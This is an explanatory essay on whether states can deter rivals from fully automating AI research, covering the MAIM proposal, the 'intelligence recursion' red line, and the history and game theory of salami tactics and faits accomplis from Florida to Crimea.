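# Incremental automation of AI research and salami tactics against deterrence red lines

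## Fully automated AI research as a red line between states

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their own AI systems to help build the next ones, and have gradually handed over more of the work of writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Some strategists expect that a state whose AI systems could do all of this work without people would pull far ahead of every other state, and they propose that rival governments deter one another from reaching that point. The proposal borrows from the theory of military deterrence and has one of the same problems, known as salami tactics, in which a rival moves toward a forbidden goal in steps so small that none may seem worth responding to.

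### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

To deter someone is to dissuade them from an action by making them expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. The defender sets a limit, and the challenger is the party it wants to hold back. A red line is a stated or understood limit that is supposed to bring a response if crossed. A trigger is the observable condition that the defender takes as showing that the challenger has crossed the red line. The trigger may not match the red line, because a limit that is easy to state can be hard to observe. "Do not prepare an invasion" is a clear demand, but the defender still has to work out whether the troops near the border are there for an exercise.

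David Abecassis illustrates these parts with the case of Taiwan in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The United States is the defender and China the challenger. The unwanted action is a large-scale attack on the island, and the implicit red line is the start of one. The United States signals that it might respond with military intervention and severe economic harm. Under its policy of strategic ambiguity, it deliberately leaves unclear exactly which act would bring which response.

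Deterrence by denial lowers the challenger's expectation of success by making the act likely to fail, for instance by arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens harm elsewhere, such as economic sanctions, so that the challenger would end up worse off even if it succeeded. Abecassis notes that strategists often regard credible denial as more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But a threat of denial must make failure nearly certain, because a challenger that expects only a delay may accept the delay.

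A defender can punish an invasion of a third country months after it happened, because the defender is still intact and armed. If the forbidden act would give the challenger overwhelming power, punishment afterwards may no longer be possible, so the defender has to stop the act while it is under way. A scheme for deterring a bid for AI dominance therefore relies more on denial than on punishment, and depends heavily on the defender noticing the bid in time.

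### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Their TIME article for general readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, draws the same parallel. It argues that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to a stable balance, and that AI may go the same way.

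Superintelligence, in this debate, means AI that vastly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give two reasons for a state to fear that a rival will build it. The first is that the rival could use it to defeat them. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than others could copy or counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Assurances of peaceful intent would not help much, since no great power would stake its survival on a rival's word. The second is that the rival could lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger every country, including the rival's allies.

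The fear of defeat rests on a belief that the state that gets there first will gain a lasting advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider the race driven by this belief dangerous and prefer to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. MAIM takes the belief as given and describes how frightened states would respond.

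On this account, states would carry out maiming attacks, acts of sabotage meant to stop or set back a rival's AI project. These range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on AI facilities to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM is a form of preemption, whereas mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation. A state disrupts the project once it sees an imminent threat to itself, and the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody ever learns who carried it out. Most of these attacks deter by denial, but the wider hostilities deter by punishment, and Abecassis points out that including them changes the character of the scheme.

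The escalation ladder orders these responses from mild to severe. Starting with the mild ones and moving up gives the challenger a chance to back down before the damage grows. It also suits a defender that does not know whether a mild measure will be enough and may have to try one to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a defender can use the lower rungs to communicate. An early, limited response can show the challenger that it has gone too far, even if the two sides never agreed on a limit.

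All of this depends on cyberattack and covert sabotage continuing to work. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attack as a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if large, state-backed AI projects become very resistant to these lesser measures. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A cautious challenger would also benefit, because a defender left with only missile strikes would have few proportionate responses to a small advance.

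Abecassis doubts that even the full ladder amounts to denial. Developers who discover sabotage can resume from an earlier saved version of their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He concedes that this is a small sample. If it is representative, a state that wanted to halt a rival would have to resort to punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

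*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether states would behave as the proposal expects, separately from whether they should. It takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the defender, and breaks the prediction into three premises. China must expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (Delaney's estimate is about 70%). Expecting that, it must take maiming actions that delay American development by at least six months (60%). The United States must then back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives the prediction about a 25% chance of being right. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, but the prediction requires all three premises to hold. One reason Delaney gives for doubting that China would act is that it would have no clear red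 line to act on.

### What counts as an intelligence recursion

The nearest thing to a red line in the proposal is what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an intelligence recursion. They define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development" and distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. "Recursion" refers to the loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then take over the designing.

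Their illustration starts from a single AI system that can do world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a person. If its developer runs 10,000 copies, that is equivalent to a million human researchers working around the clock. Progress would probably not speed up a millionfold, because the copies would have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments. But the argument requires far less than that. The three observe that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

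A rival has reason to care because a recursion could turn a lead of months into one of years. Suppose one state begins a recursion while a second, six months behind, still works at the ordinary pace. By the time the second state reaches the point where the first one started, the first will have made five years of ordinary progress, assuming it works at ten times the ordinary pace for the whole six months. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja are not reassured by how close American and Chinese AI are today. They add that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, which makes it hard for a government to dismiss the idea as speculation.

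Recursion also appeals as a red line because it should take time. Hendrycks gives "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. He expects such an effort to last for months, and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it. Abecassis replies that others find much faster recursion plausible, in which case a defender might recognise it too late to act.

AI-assisted research falls outside the definition, however heavy the assistance. In one laboratory, programmers might occasionally accept a line of code that an AI system suggests. In another, AI systems might write nearly all the code, propose most of the experiments and run them overnight, while a handful of people choose among the proposals each morning. Read literally, the definition permits both, because people in the second laboratory still make decisions and its research is therefore not fully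 autonomous. Yet the second laboratory is far closer to a recursion than to the first laboratory, and it may have much of the speed-up that makes a recursion frightening.

Drawing the line so far out is sensible in one respect, because governments want the medicines, software and economic growth that AI may bring, and a line that forbade AI assistance would also forbid ordinary AI development. Abecassis reads *Superintelligence Strategy* as aiming to let states keep the benefits of safe progress while avoiding escalation. But such a line permits a wide range of activity right up to the limit. Abecassis describes the resulting gap as a very short "breakout" distance, a term from nuclear nonproliferation for the step from tolerated work to a usable weapon. Here the tolerated work might be autonomous software development, and the weapon might be one that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A defender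 that waits until fully automated researchers are deployed is reacting about as late as it could.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

To judge whether MAIM could work, Abecassis draws up a checklist from the wider literature on deterrence. In slightly different words, it requires that:

1. The challenger cannot carry out the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The defender can monitor the line.
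3. The defender can communicate the line clearly.
4. The challenger believes that the defender is able to carry out its threat.
5. The challenger believes that the defender is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the challenger's possible net gain.
7. The challenger responds to costs and benefits when it makes decisions.

Abecassis finds problems with almost every item on this list. Sabotage that only delays a project weakens the defender's claim that it can stop the project. Permanent dominance is such a large prize that almost any threatened harm looks small in comparison, and leaders who believe a rival is about to win may accept risks they would normally refuse. These objections would apply even if full automation arrived overnight. Gradual automation adds problems with the red line itself, because a state may not have to cross it, a crossing may go unnoticed,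 and the two sides may define the line differently.

It should be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. Rivals fear automated research because of the lead it would bring, so a line at full automation would meet this requirement if research accelerated sharply only when the last few human decisions were removed. But if heavily assisted research, with people still approving each project, already ran at five times the ordinary pace, a decade of progress would take two years without any recursion in the strict sense. The line would protect rivals less if more of the gains came before full autonomy. The fivefold figure is hypothetical, and nobody knows how the gains would be spread along the way.

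Monitoring is hard partly because developers themselves cannot reliably predict how good a model will be at AI research. They do not build a separate, recognisable machine for automating it. Training a model to program well probably also makes it better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended that. Developers can then extend its abilities with additional tuning or with software that lets it work through long tasks on its own. A foreign government has to follow all this from a distance, partly by interpreting what the developers believe. Crossing the line may also leave no physical sign, because a datacenter can run the same chips at the same power before and after people stop reviewing the experiments.

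In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to the scheme is poor visibility. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could remedy this by using the threat of maiming to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a defender can threaten credibly over a red line only if it can tell when a rival has crossed it, and here it would need the inspections to tell. The defender could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI projects until the rival allowed inspections, but Abecassis calls such coercion apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist it.

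The rule "do not fully automate AI research" sounds clear, but it is hard to say exactly what would break it. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines for autonomous research would be effective, and even supporters saw problems in putting them into practice. One difficulty was that self-improvement has no obvious lower limit. An AI system that optimises a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, has arguably improved its own workings. A precise rule would remove that vagueness, but "the more concrete your red line," one participant said, the further it drifts from the danger that prompted it. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory was more favourable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Hendrycks and Khoja deny that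 a red line has to be precise in order to deter.

Abecassis and Delaney both warned in 2025 that a state could approach recursive self-improvement through small steps, none of which clearly crossed the line. Abecassis, who compares the problem with those of Ukraine and Taiwan, expects the speed-up that AI researchers get from the best models to rise smoothly. Delaney calls recursive self-improvement, a candidate red line, "quite fuzzy and continuous", and imagines the United States slowly adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs, so that China never sees a jump that would prompt it to intervene. This could happen without deceit, since a company that simply wanted better tools could make the same series of small gains as a government trying to slip past the line. A rival would have to decide that one of those gains, perhaps no larger than the one before it, justified an attack.

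## Salami tactics, faits accomplis and the gray zone

Deterrence theorists knew this difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated it with a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts only his bare feet in, so he is not yet "in" the water. If the parent allows this, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he starts wading, and when he goes a little deeper he argues that it averages out because he keeps coming back. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

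Salami tactics work because commitments don't specify exactly what would trigger a response. Sometimes this is deliberate. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese mainland held by the government in Taiwan, depending on whether the attack looked like the start of an assault on Taiwan itself. More often, states couldn't spell out a commitment in full even if they wanted to. However firmly a state promises to defend a border, it is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across. The commitment doesn't apply below some threshold, and Schelling adds that the threshold itself is usually unclear.

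If there is no sharp difference between a minor transgression and a major affront, a challenger can begin with an intrusion too small to provoke a reaction and gradually enlarge it, never presenting the sudden challenge that the defender promised to answer. One of Schelling's examples is the "volunteers" whom Soviet-bloc countries sent into trouble spots. Sending them did not quite invoke the other side's commitment, but it made that commitment look "porous and infirm". The challenger therefore gains from both the step itself and the doubt about whether the defender would respond to a larger one. The Diplomat's *A Holiday Primer on Salami Slicing* similarly observes that a slice usually has more strategic than intrinsic value.

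The name predates Schelling's book and, according to Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021), goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi explained how he had beaten his domestic rivals. He claimed to have pushed them into abandoning larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Each expulsion presumably left fewer people to resist the next. Among states, according to The Diplomat, the method should work best against a coalition whose members are not equally committed. The Diplomat cites Nazi Germany as the classic case, which took small steps against the restrictions of the Versailles settlement between 1933 and 1939.

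Maass, a political scientist, defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a deliberate change to the status quo, made without the other side's consent, which the other side must then accept or try to reverse. Salami tactics therefore require a lasting rivalry in which each side counts the other's gains as its own losses. They do not require a master plan, because a state may simply take opportunities as earlier successes create them. Maass treats salami tactics as a policy, not an outcome, so a state that hoped to go further but failed at the first slice was still using them. Because the definition requires a rival and a deliberate encroachment, it may exclude a company that is only improving its own tools.

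### Faits accomplis, probes and the gray zone

People often call any unwelcome act short of war "salami tactics", which blurs some useful distinctions. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2018) distinguishes three ways to take something, using the example of an armed robber who meets a man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), demand the wallet and threaten to shoot (coercion), or grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back (a fait accompli). Altman's examples among states are Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 for brute force, Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland in 1938 for coercion, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 for the fait accompli.

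A fait accompli differs from coercion because the challenger takes the gain instead of receiving it as a concession. It can therefore succeed without a credible threat, although one helps the challenger keep what it has taken. It differs from brute force because the victim can still fight, so the challenger has to keep its aims limited enough that the victim chooses not to.

Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, classifies faits accomplis by whether they are gradual or decisive and whether they involve a threat. When the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, he did it in one step and without threatening anyone. Schelling's salami tactics are the gradual variety. Each step the defender accepts becomes the new status quo, which makes the next step look small in comparison. The disadvantage for the challenger is that a series of steps is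 more alarming than a single incident.

In a probe, by contrast, the challenger stops a convoy or flies over a border to learn what the defender will do. If it meets resistance, it says that the act was an accident or that nobody authorised it. A probe is useful because the challenger can easily back out, whereas a fait accompli works best when the defender cannot easily undo it. A probe can also turn into a fait accompli. If nobody objects, Schelling writes, the challenger continues or enlarges the operation and so establishes a precedent. North Korea's history of small attacks on South Korea is a mixed case. Jackson describes the attacks as recurring probes, calibrated to stay below the point where the American–South Korean alliance would retaliate, but he also thinks that they are meant to wear down the alliance's credibility.

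"Gray zone" is the broadest of these terms. It covers competitive action beyond ordinary peacetime rivalry but short of open conflict. The term describes where an action falls between peace and war, not how the action produces a gain. A disinformation campaign, for example, can belong to the gray zone without changing any fact that the other side must accept or reverse. Maass grants that the term draws attention to modern aggressors' reliance on means short of war, but finds it too broad to guide policy precisely. Jackson suspects that it became popular because policymakers were worried about faits accomplis and had no better word for them.

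The choice of term can affect the response. China has expanded its control in the South China Sea through gray-zone patrols and construction, including artificial islands on reefs in the disputed Spratly archipelago. Altman asks whether the island-building is coercion or a fait accompli. If it is coercion, it is a contest of resolve that the more determined side wins. If it is a fait accompli, the outcome depends on which side has the better unilateral move. He illustrates the danger of thinking only about coercion with a statement by Rex Tillerson, then the nominee for US secretary of state. In January 2017 Tillerson told senators that the United States would have to send China a clear signal to stop building and that China would not be allowed access to the islands. The islands already existed, so the signal would have had to persuade China to give up something it held.

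### Weak points in a red line

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) describes international crises as contests in which the challenger tries to make gains on its own, by fait accompli, and the defender tries to set red lines that deter it from doing so. Many scholars have instead treated crises as contests of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight. In Altman's account, a side wins by taking as much as it can without crossing the other's line and openly firing. He bases this account on declassified documents about the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In Berlin, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western half of the city, and the Western powers flew supplies in over the blockade. Neither side could easily have undone the other's move without shooting.

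On this account a challenger looks for flaws in the line and may care less about the defender's nerve. Altman identifies four weaknesses, all of them types of gray area. They are easiest to see with a defender that wants to stop a rival from building a nuclear weapon:

- The line may be arbitrary. A limit on uranium enrichment at 20% has no natural landmark to support it, and a defender will struggle to explain why 21% is a reason for war.
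- It may be imprecise. A ban on "weapons-related research" leaves room for argument about which research is related to weapons.
- It may be incomplete. A ban on separating plutonium does nothing about uranium enrichment, which is another route to a bomb.
- It may be unverifiable. A ban on hidden centrifuge plants has little force if the defender cannot find them.

Salami tactics are most useful against arbitrary and imprecise red lines, because no particular small step stands out as the violation. A challenger has less need for them against incomplete or unverifiable lines, since it can get around an incomplete line in one move and cross an unverifiable one in secret.

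These weaknesses can also combine. In 2012 President Barack Obama said that the Syrian government would cross a red line if it moved or used "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. When signs of chemical attacks began to accumulate, RUSI's *Red Lines and Syrian Chemical Weapons* warned that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, might conclude that he could use chemical weapons without consequences as long as he used them on a small scale and kept the circumstances uncertain. This approach would exploit both the imprecision of "a whole bunch" and the difficulty of verifying a violation. Obama could not respond to every report without risking a war over false evidence, as had happened in Iraq.

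Altman's data on territory suggest that challengers look for such gaps. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. In a later article, which Maass cites, Altman found that states had made about nine territorial gains by fait accompli for every one they had won by threats since the First World War. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, extends the record to 2024, with 175 attempts at conquest. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, small seizures have persisted, and the fait accompli is now the main method. But miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars of that period.

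It is uncertain how far these figures apply beyond territory. An article in War on the Rocks objects that most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration of mountains, usually in long-running disputes. A defender may tolerate the loss of an uninhabited island and still fight for something it needs to survive. Peacetime campaigns that repeatedly take territory from the same state are also much rarer than single seizures, with only a handful since 1918, including Germany's in the 1930s and those of several states in the Spratly Islands over several decades. The figures are therefore better evidence that a limited seizure often works than that a long series of them does.

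### When states choose small steps

Maass uses a simple two-stage game to work out when salami tactics should appeal to a government. In the first stage, a state decides whether to attempt a fait accompli, which has a downside for the state but gives it more influence and perhaps the chance of further gains. In the second stage, its rival decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate, which can mean sanctions or other measures short of war. Retaliation has a downside for the rival, but it punishes the state and has some chance of restoring the old situation. The rival does not know what the state will do next, so the two may have very different expectations about later steps.

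Maass derives five conditions from the game. Salami tactics are most attractive when:

1. Retaliation would cost the rival a great deal. The state can raise this cost by threatening to hit back and by talking publicly about the danger of escalation.
2. The rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the change. This gives the state a reason to alter the situation on the ground quickly, so that retaliation can only punish it.
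3. The step is cheap to carry out. Places at the edge of the rival's interests are good targets, especially if local people or private adventurers will do some of the work.
4. The rival has little fear of further steps. The state can calm it by offering a respectable justification, promising that its aims are limited or blaming someone else. Hitler justified the annexation of Austria by appealing to national self-determination.
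5. The state expects the first gain to lead to others. Even a failed attempt may reveal what the rival cares about.

The last two conditions are in tension. A state with large ambitions has the most to gain from a series of small steps, but the more often and brazenly it takes them, the harder it is to pretend that each is the last. Maass therefore expects a sensible government to limit its pace.

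In the game, a state can also go ahead while expecting punishment, even if the rival can retaliate with little harm to itself and fears what comes next. It is enough that the rival is unlikely to reverse the change and that the state values the gain more than avoiding the punishment.

Maass examines two cases, the American acquisition of Florida and Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine, and finds all five conditions in both, though they are two centuries apart and involve very different governments. But he chose them because they fit the assumptions of the game, and the aggressor gained territory in both. They illustrate how the conditions can work together, but we cannot use them to estimate how often a government that meets all five conditions holds back, or how often one that acts is stopped.

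### Florida, 1810–1819

At the start of the nineteenth century, Spain controlled the Florida coast, including the mouths of several rivers that American farmers used to export their crops. Thomas Jefferson tried to buy the territory and failed, and his successors, James Madison and James Monroe, took it in pieces.

The first piece was the district around Baton Rouge, in what was then West Florida. In 1810 Madison sent a single agent, William Wykoff, to tell the residents that the United States would welcome them if they separated from Spain, and had the governor of Mississippi prepare a militia. In September local rebels seized the Spanish fort and declared independence, without any formal American military commitment. A month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the district, citing the breakdown of order there.

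Madison's agent George Mathews next tried to take East Florida. He gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and took the town of Fernandina and Amelia Island in March 1812. Britain protested and Madison disavowed Mathews, but he told the governor of Georgia not to force the Patriots to hand the land back to Spain. The following year Congress authorised the capture of Mobile, which surrendered without a fight.

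The largest step came in 1818. General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than 1,000 men, under orders to deal with Seminole raids, and then seized every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. Monroe told the Spanish negotiator that Jackson had exceeded his orders, but his secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, used the result in the negotiations and warned that if Spain waited much longer it would have no Florida left to cede. In 1819 Spain ceded the territory in exchange for a fixed border across the continent and a US agreement to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain.

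Spain's implicit red line was an open attack by the United States. Until 1818, American leaders mostly avoided crossing it by letting rebels and adventurers act first. The occupation of Mobile came closer to crossing it, and Jackson's campaign was an invasion by any ordinary standard, but by then Spain was too weak to enforce it. Maass reports that Spanish leaders grudgingly declined to treat the invasion as a cause for war.

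Spain gave way mainly because it was weak, not because of the value of any one fort. A civil war from 1808 to 1813 had left it unprepared to fight, its garrisons in Florida were small and badly defended, and independence movements were breaking up its empire in Latin America. Spain hoped for help from the other European monarchies, but at a conference in October 1818 Britain secured an agreement to deny it military aid. Adams then threatened to recognise the new Latin American republics, which would have hurt Spain more than losing Florida. The fixed border was the best concession Spain could get, but it did not satisfy American ambitions for long. Six years after giving up any claim to Texas, Adams instructed the American minister to Mexico to ask for a border further west.

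### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union also moved into Cuba step by step, but there the United States responded. Schelling writes that the Soviets "played this game in Cuba for a long time", either not realising that the United States would tolerate only so much or hoping that it would tolerate more as it got used to their presence.

During the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba anti-aircraft missiles, other weapons and troops. President Kennedy tolerated these deliveries, but in September he publicly distinguished defensive arms from offensive missiles that could strike the United States, and warned of the gravest consequences if such missiles appeared. His warning set an unusually clear limit on the Soviet build-up. Soviet officials insisted that the weapons were defensive while the Soviet Union secretly installed nuclear missiles. In October American reconnaissance aircraft photographed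 the missile sites before they were all operational.

The slice that provoked the response was therefore much larger than those before it, and it crossed a line Kennedy had drawn only weeks earlier. If the missiles had become operational before he announced their discovery, he would have faced a fait accompli, and trying to reverse it would have been more dangerous.

Kennedy still had to choose a response. An air strike would have been quick and decisive, but *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* explains that he believed Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was capable of retreating and did not want to corner him. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, although any public demand was bound to put Khrushchev's prestige at stake. On 22 October he announced the blockade on television and demanded that the missiles be dismantled and removed. He added that the United States would treat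 any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack and would retaliate in full.

A defender can also get around its opponent's commitment by staying below the opponent's threshold, as the United States did by blockading Cuba. Schelling points out that an invasion would have been a sudden act that required a response, but cutting off supplies does little on the first day and not much more on the second. A blockade also leaves the next decision to the other side. The Soviet statement of 23 October called the American action piracy and an affront to Cuba, but did not directly address the demand about the missiles. Schelling reads the statement as an effort to loosen the Soviet commitment to Cuba, so that the blockade would not oblige Moscow to respond with force.

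On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The United States had reversed the step that crossed its line, but the Soviet Union kept its alliance with Cuba and the earlier gains that Kennedy had tolerated.

Schelling concludes that salami tactics do not always work, because uncertainty about a commitment can deter challenges as well as invite them. A challenger that cannot tell which step will bring a response may be less willing to exploit gaps in the commitment, especially if the defender has sometimes reacted when it did not have to.

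### Georgia and Ukraine, 2008–2014

A defender can also respond without undoing the gain. For years Russia subsidised the separatist government of South Ossetia, a region of Georgia, and gave Russian passports to the region's inhabitants. In 2008, after separatist attacks provoked the Georgian president into assaulting the region, Russia invaded and in five days detached South Ossetia and another region, Abkhazia. Its forces later moved some border fences forward at night, taking further slices of territory. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but otherwise did not retaliate.

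In February 2014 Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms set up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine and occupied the parliament, airports and military bases. President Vladimir Putin first described them as local self-defence groups and only later admitted that Russian servicemen had taken part. Ukraine's interim government told its personnel not to resist, partly for fear of giving Russia a pretext for a wider invasion. Neither Ukraine nor Georgia belonged to NATO, so Russia had not triggered the commitment most likely to bring American troops into the fight, and President Obama ruled out war.

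This time the United States and the European Union did impose sanctions, and the Russian prime minister estimated at the end of 2015 that they had cost Russia more than $100 billion. Russia still kept Crimea, and Maass argues that Putin probably expected some punishment and accepted it. Putin secured the naval base at Sevastopol, halted Ukraine's progress toward NATO, and saw his approval rating rise by about 20 points. He may well have underestimated the cost, because the sanctions coincided with a fall in the oil price that he probably did not foresee. In February 2022 Russia gave up small steps and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

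Maass thinks that the overthrow of Ukraine's pro-Russian president in 2014 took Putin by surprise, and that he seized Crimea to save what he could rather than to continue a campaign begun in 2008. The Diplomat similarly suggests that China's moves at sea may result less from a long-range plan than from a government struggling to manage events as they come. A defender sees much the same sequence of steps whether or not the steps were planned. If it prepares to resist a campaign that does not exist, its preparations can cause the escalation it was trying to avoid.

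## Why a defender lets small steps pass

A defender that sees one small step cannot tell how many will follow, so it has to weigh the price of responding now against a loss that may never come. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. It has three quantities:

- K is the cost of responding, including the risk that the conflict escalates.
- R is the loss still to come if the challenger continues to the end.
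- p is the probability, in the defender's judgement, that the challenger will continue to the end.

Assume for now that a response always stops further loss but cannot recover what the challenger has already taken, and that a challenger stops at once unless it intends to continue to the end. A defender that does nothing then has an expected further loss of p × R, where p is the probability that the challenger intends to continue to the end and R is the remaining loss if it does. A defender that responds loses K, so responding is worthwhile when p × R is greater than K.

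K can be much larger than any one slice. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that "many territories are just not worth a war," especially one that can get out of hand.

Suppose K is 20 and the challenger's whole campaign would inflict a total loss of 100 on the defender. With each step the defender becomes more suspicious, but it also has less left to save. The table applies the same rise in suspicion to two campaigns, a front-loaded one in which most of the loss comes early and a back-loaded one in which most of it comes late.

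| Stage | p | R, front-loaded | p × R | R, back-loaded | p × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 90 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 75 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 60 | 54 |

In the front-loaded campaign, the expected loss never reaches 20, so the defender never acts. It loses 100, five times the loss from a response. At the first stage, it could still save everything but sees only a 10% chance that it needs to act. By the fourth stage, it is almost sure of the challenger's intentions, but it would lose as much by responding as it could still save.

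In the back-loaded campaign, the same defender acts at the second stage, because it still has 90 to save when its suspicion reaches 30%. It loses 10 to the first slice and another 20 by responding, far less than the 100 it would otherwise lose. Losses from automating AI research might follow this pattern if most of the acceleration came near the end.

In the back-loaded campaign, the defender acts only if its suspicion rises. If p stayed at 0.1, the expected loss would fall from 10 to 6 and the defender would do nothing. For p to rise from 0.1 to 0.3, the defender must think that a challenger that wants everything is about four times as likely to take the latest step as one with limited aims. A step that both are equally likely to take leaves p unchanged, which is why it helps a challenger to have an innocent explanation for each step.

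Dong (2023) models how such explanations become less believable over time. In the model, a rising state drags out negotiations while it grows stronger, and hides its deliberate delays among natural ones. The opponent's uncertainty can reduce the risk of war, but only in the short term. As the delay gets longer, the opponent infers that it is probably intentional and starts a preventive war.

### Responses that fail or come too late

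We have assumed so far that every response works. Suppose instead that a response works with probability q. The defender incurs K either way, so responding is worthwhile only when q × p × R is greater than K. With a 50% chance of success, the expected savings in the back-loaded campaign are 5, 13.5, 22.5 and 27, and the defender waits until the third stage to respond. If the chance of success is below about 37%, the defender never responds.

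The game in Maass's *Salami Tactics* produces a similar condition. The rival accepts a fait accompli if the cost of retaliating is greater than the probability of reversing the change, multiplied by the sum of what it has just lost and what it fears losing later. Successful retaliation also recovers the latest slice. In the front-loaded campaign, where the first slice is worth 50, a defender that could recover that slice at the second stage would have 65 to gain from a successful response instead of 15, and would respond even with a one-in-three chance of success.

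Delay can also stop a defender from acting. If a response takes effect one stage late, the defender loses the next slice and can save only later ones. In the back-loaded campaign, a response at the second stage would then save an expected 22.5 (0.3 × 75), which is barely enough to justify acting. With a delay of two stages, it would save only 18. If the challenger takes the last 60 in a single step, a response at the third stage would come into effect after everything was lost. The defender therefore never acts, even though the losses are back-loaded.

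A one-stage delay alone still leaves the defender a reason to act at the second stage, and a 50% chance of failure alone still leaves it a reason to act at the third. When both apply, the expected saving never rises above 18, so the defender has no reason to act at any stage.

Demanding that the challenger stop can also cause delay. In *National Security Strategy* (2014), a set of lecture notes on deterrence, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that such a demand needs a deadline. He criticises the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson for telling the Soviet Union that he would wait until hell froze over for an answer about the missiles in Cuba. The Soviets could have used the time to make the missiles operational.

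### How far ahead the defender looks

A short-sighted defender compares what it would lose by responding, here 20, with the value of the latest slice alone. In the back-loaded campaign, the first three slices are worth 10, 15 and 15, so the defender does nothing until the challenger takes the last 60, when nothing is left to protect. A challenger can take any amount from such a defender as long as each slice is worth less than 20.

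A defender that looked ahead would not make this mistake. If it were certain that ten slices of 10 were coming, it would respond to the first, because it would give up 20 to save 90. The small size of each slice explains why a defender that ignores the future lets them pass, but it is not enough to explain why a more careful one does.

One reason to let a small step pass is that waiting brings information. The rule above compares responding now with never responding, but a defender can also wait one stage and then decide. At the second stage of the back-loaded campaign, if one more step would raise p from 0.3 to 0.6, and a challenger bent on everything would certainly take that step, the defender must expect it with a probability of one half. If the step comes, the defender loses 15 and then another 20 by responding. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 17.5, against 20 for responding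 at once. A careful defender would wait at the second stage and respond at the third, when the expected loss from waiting again would be more than 23.

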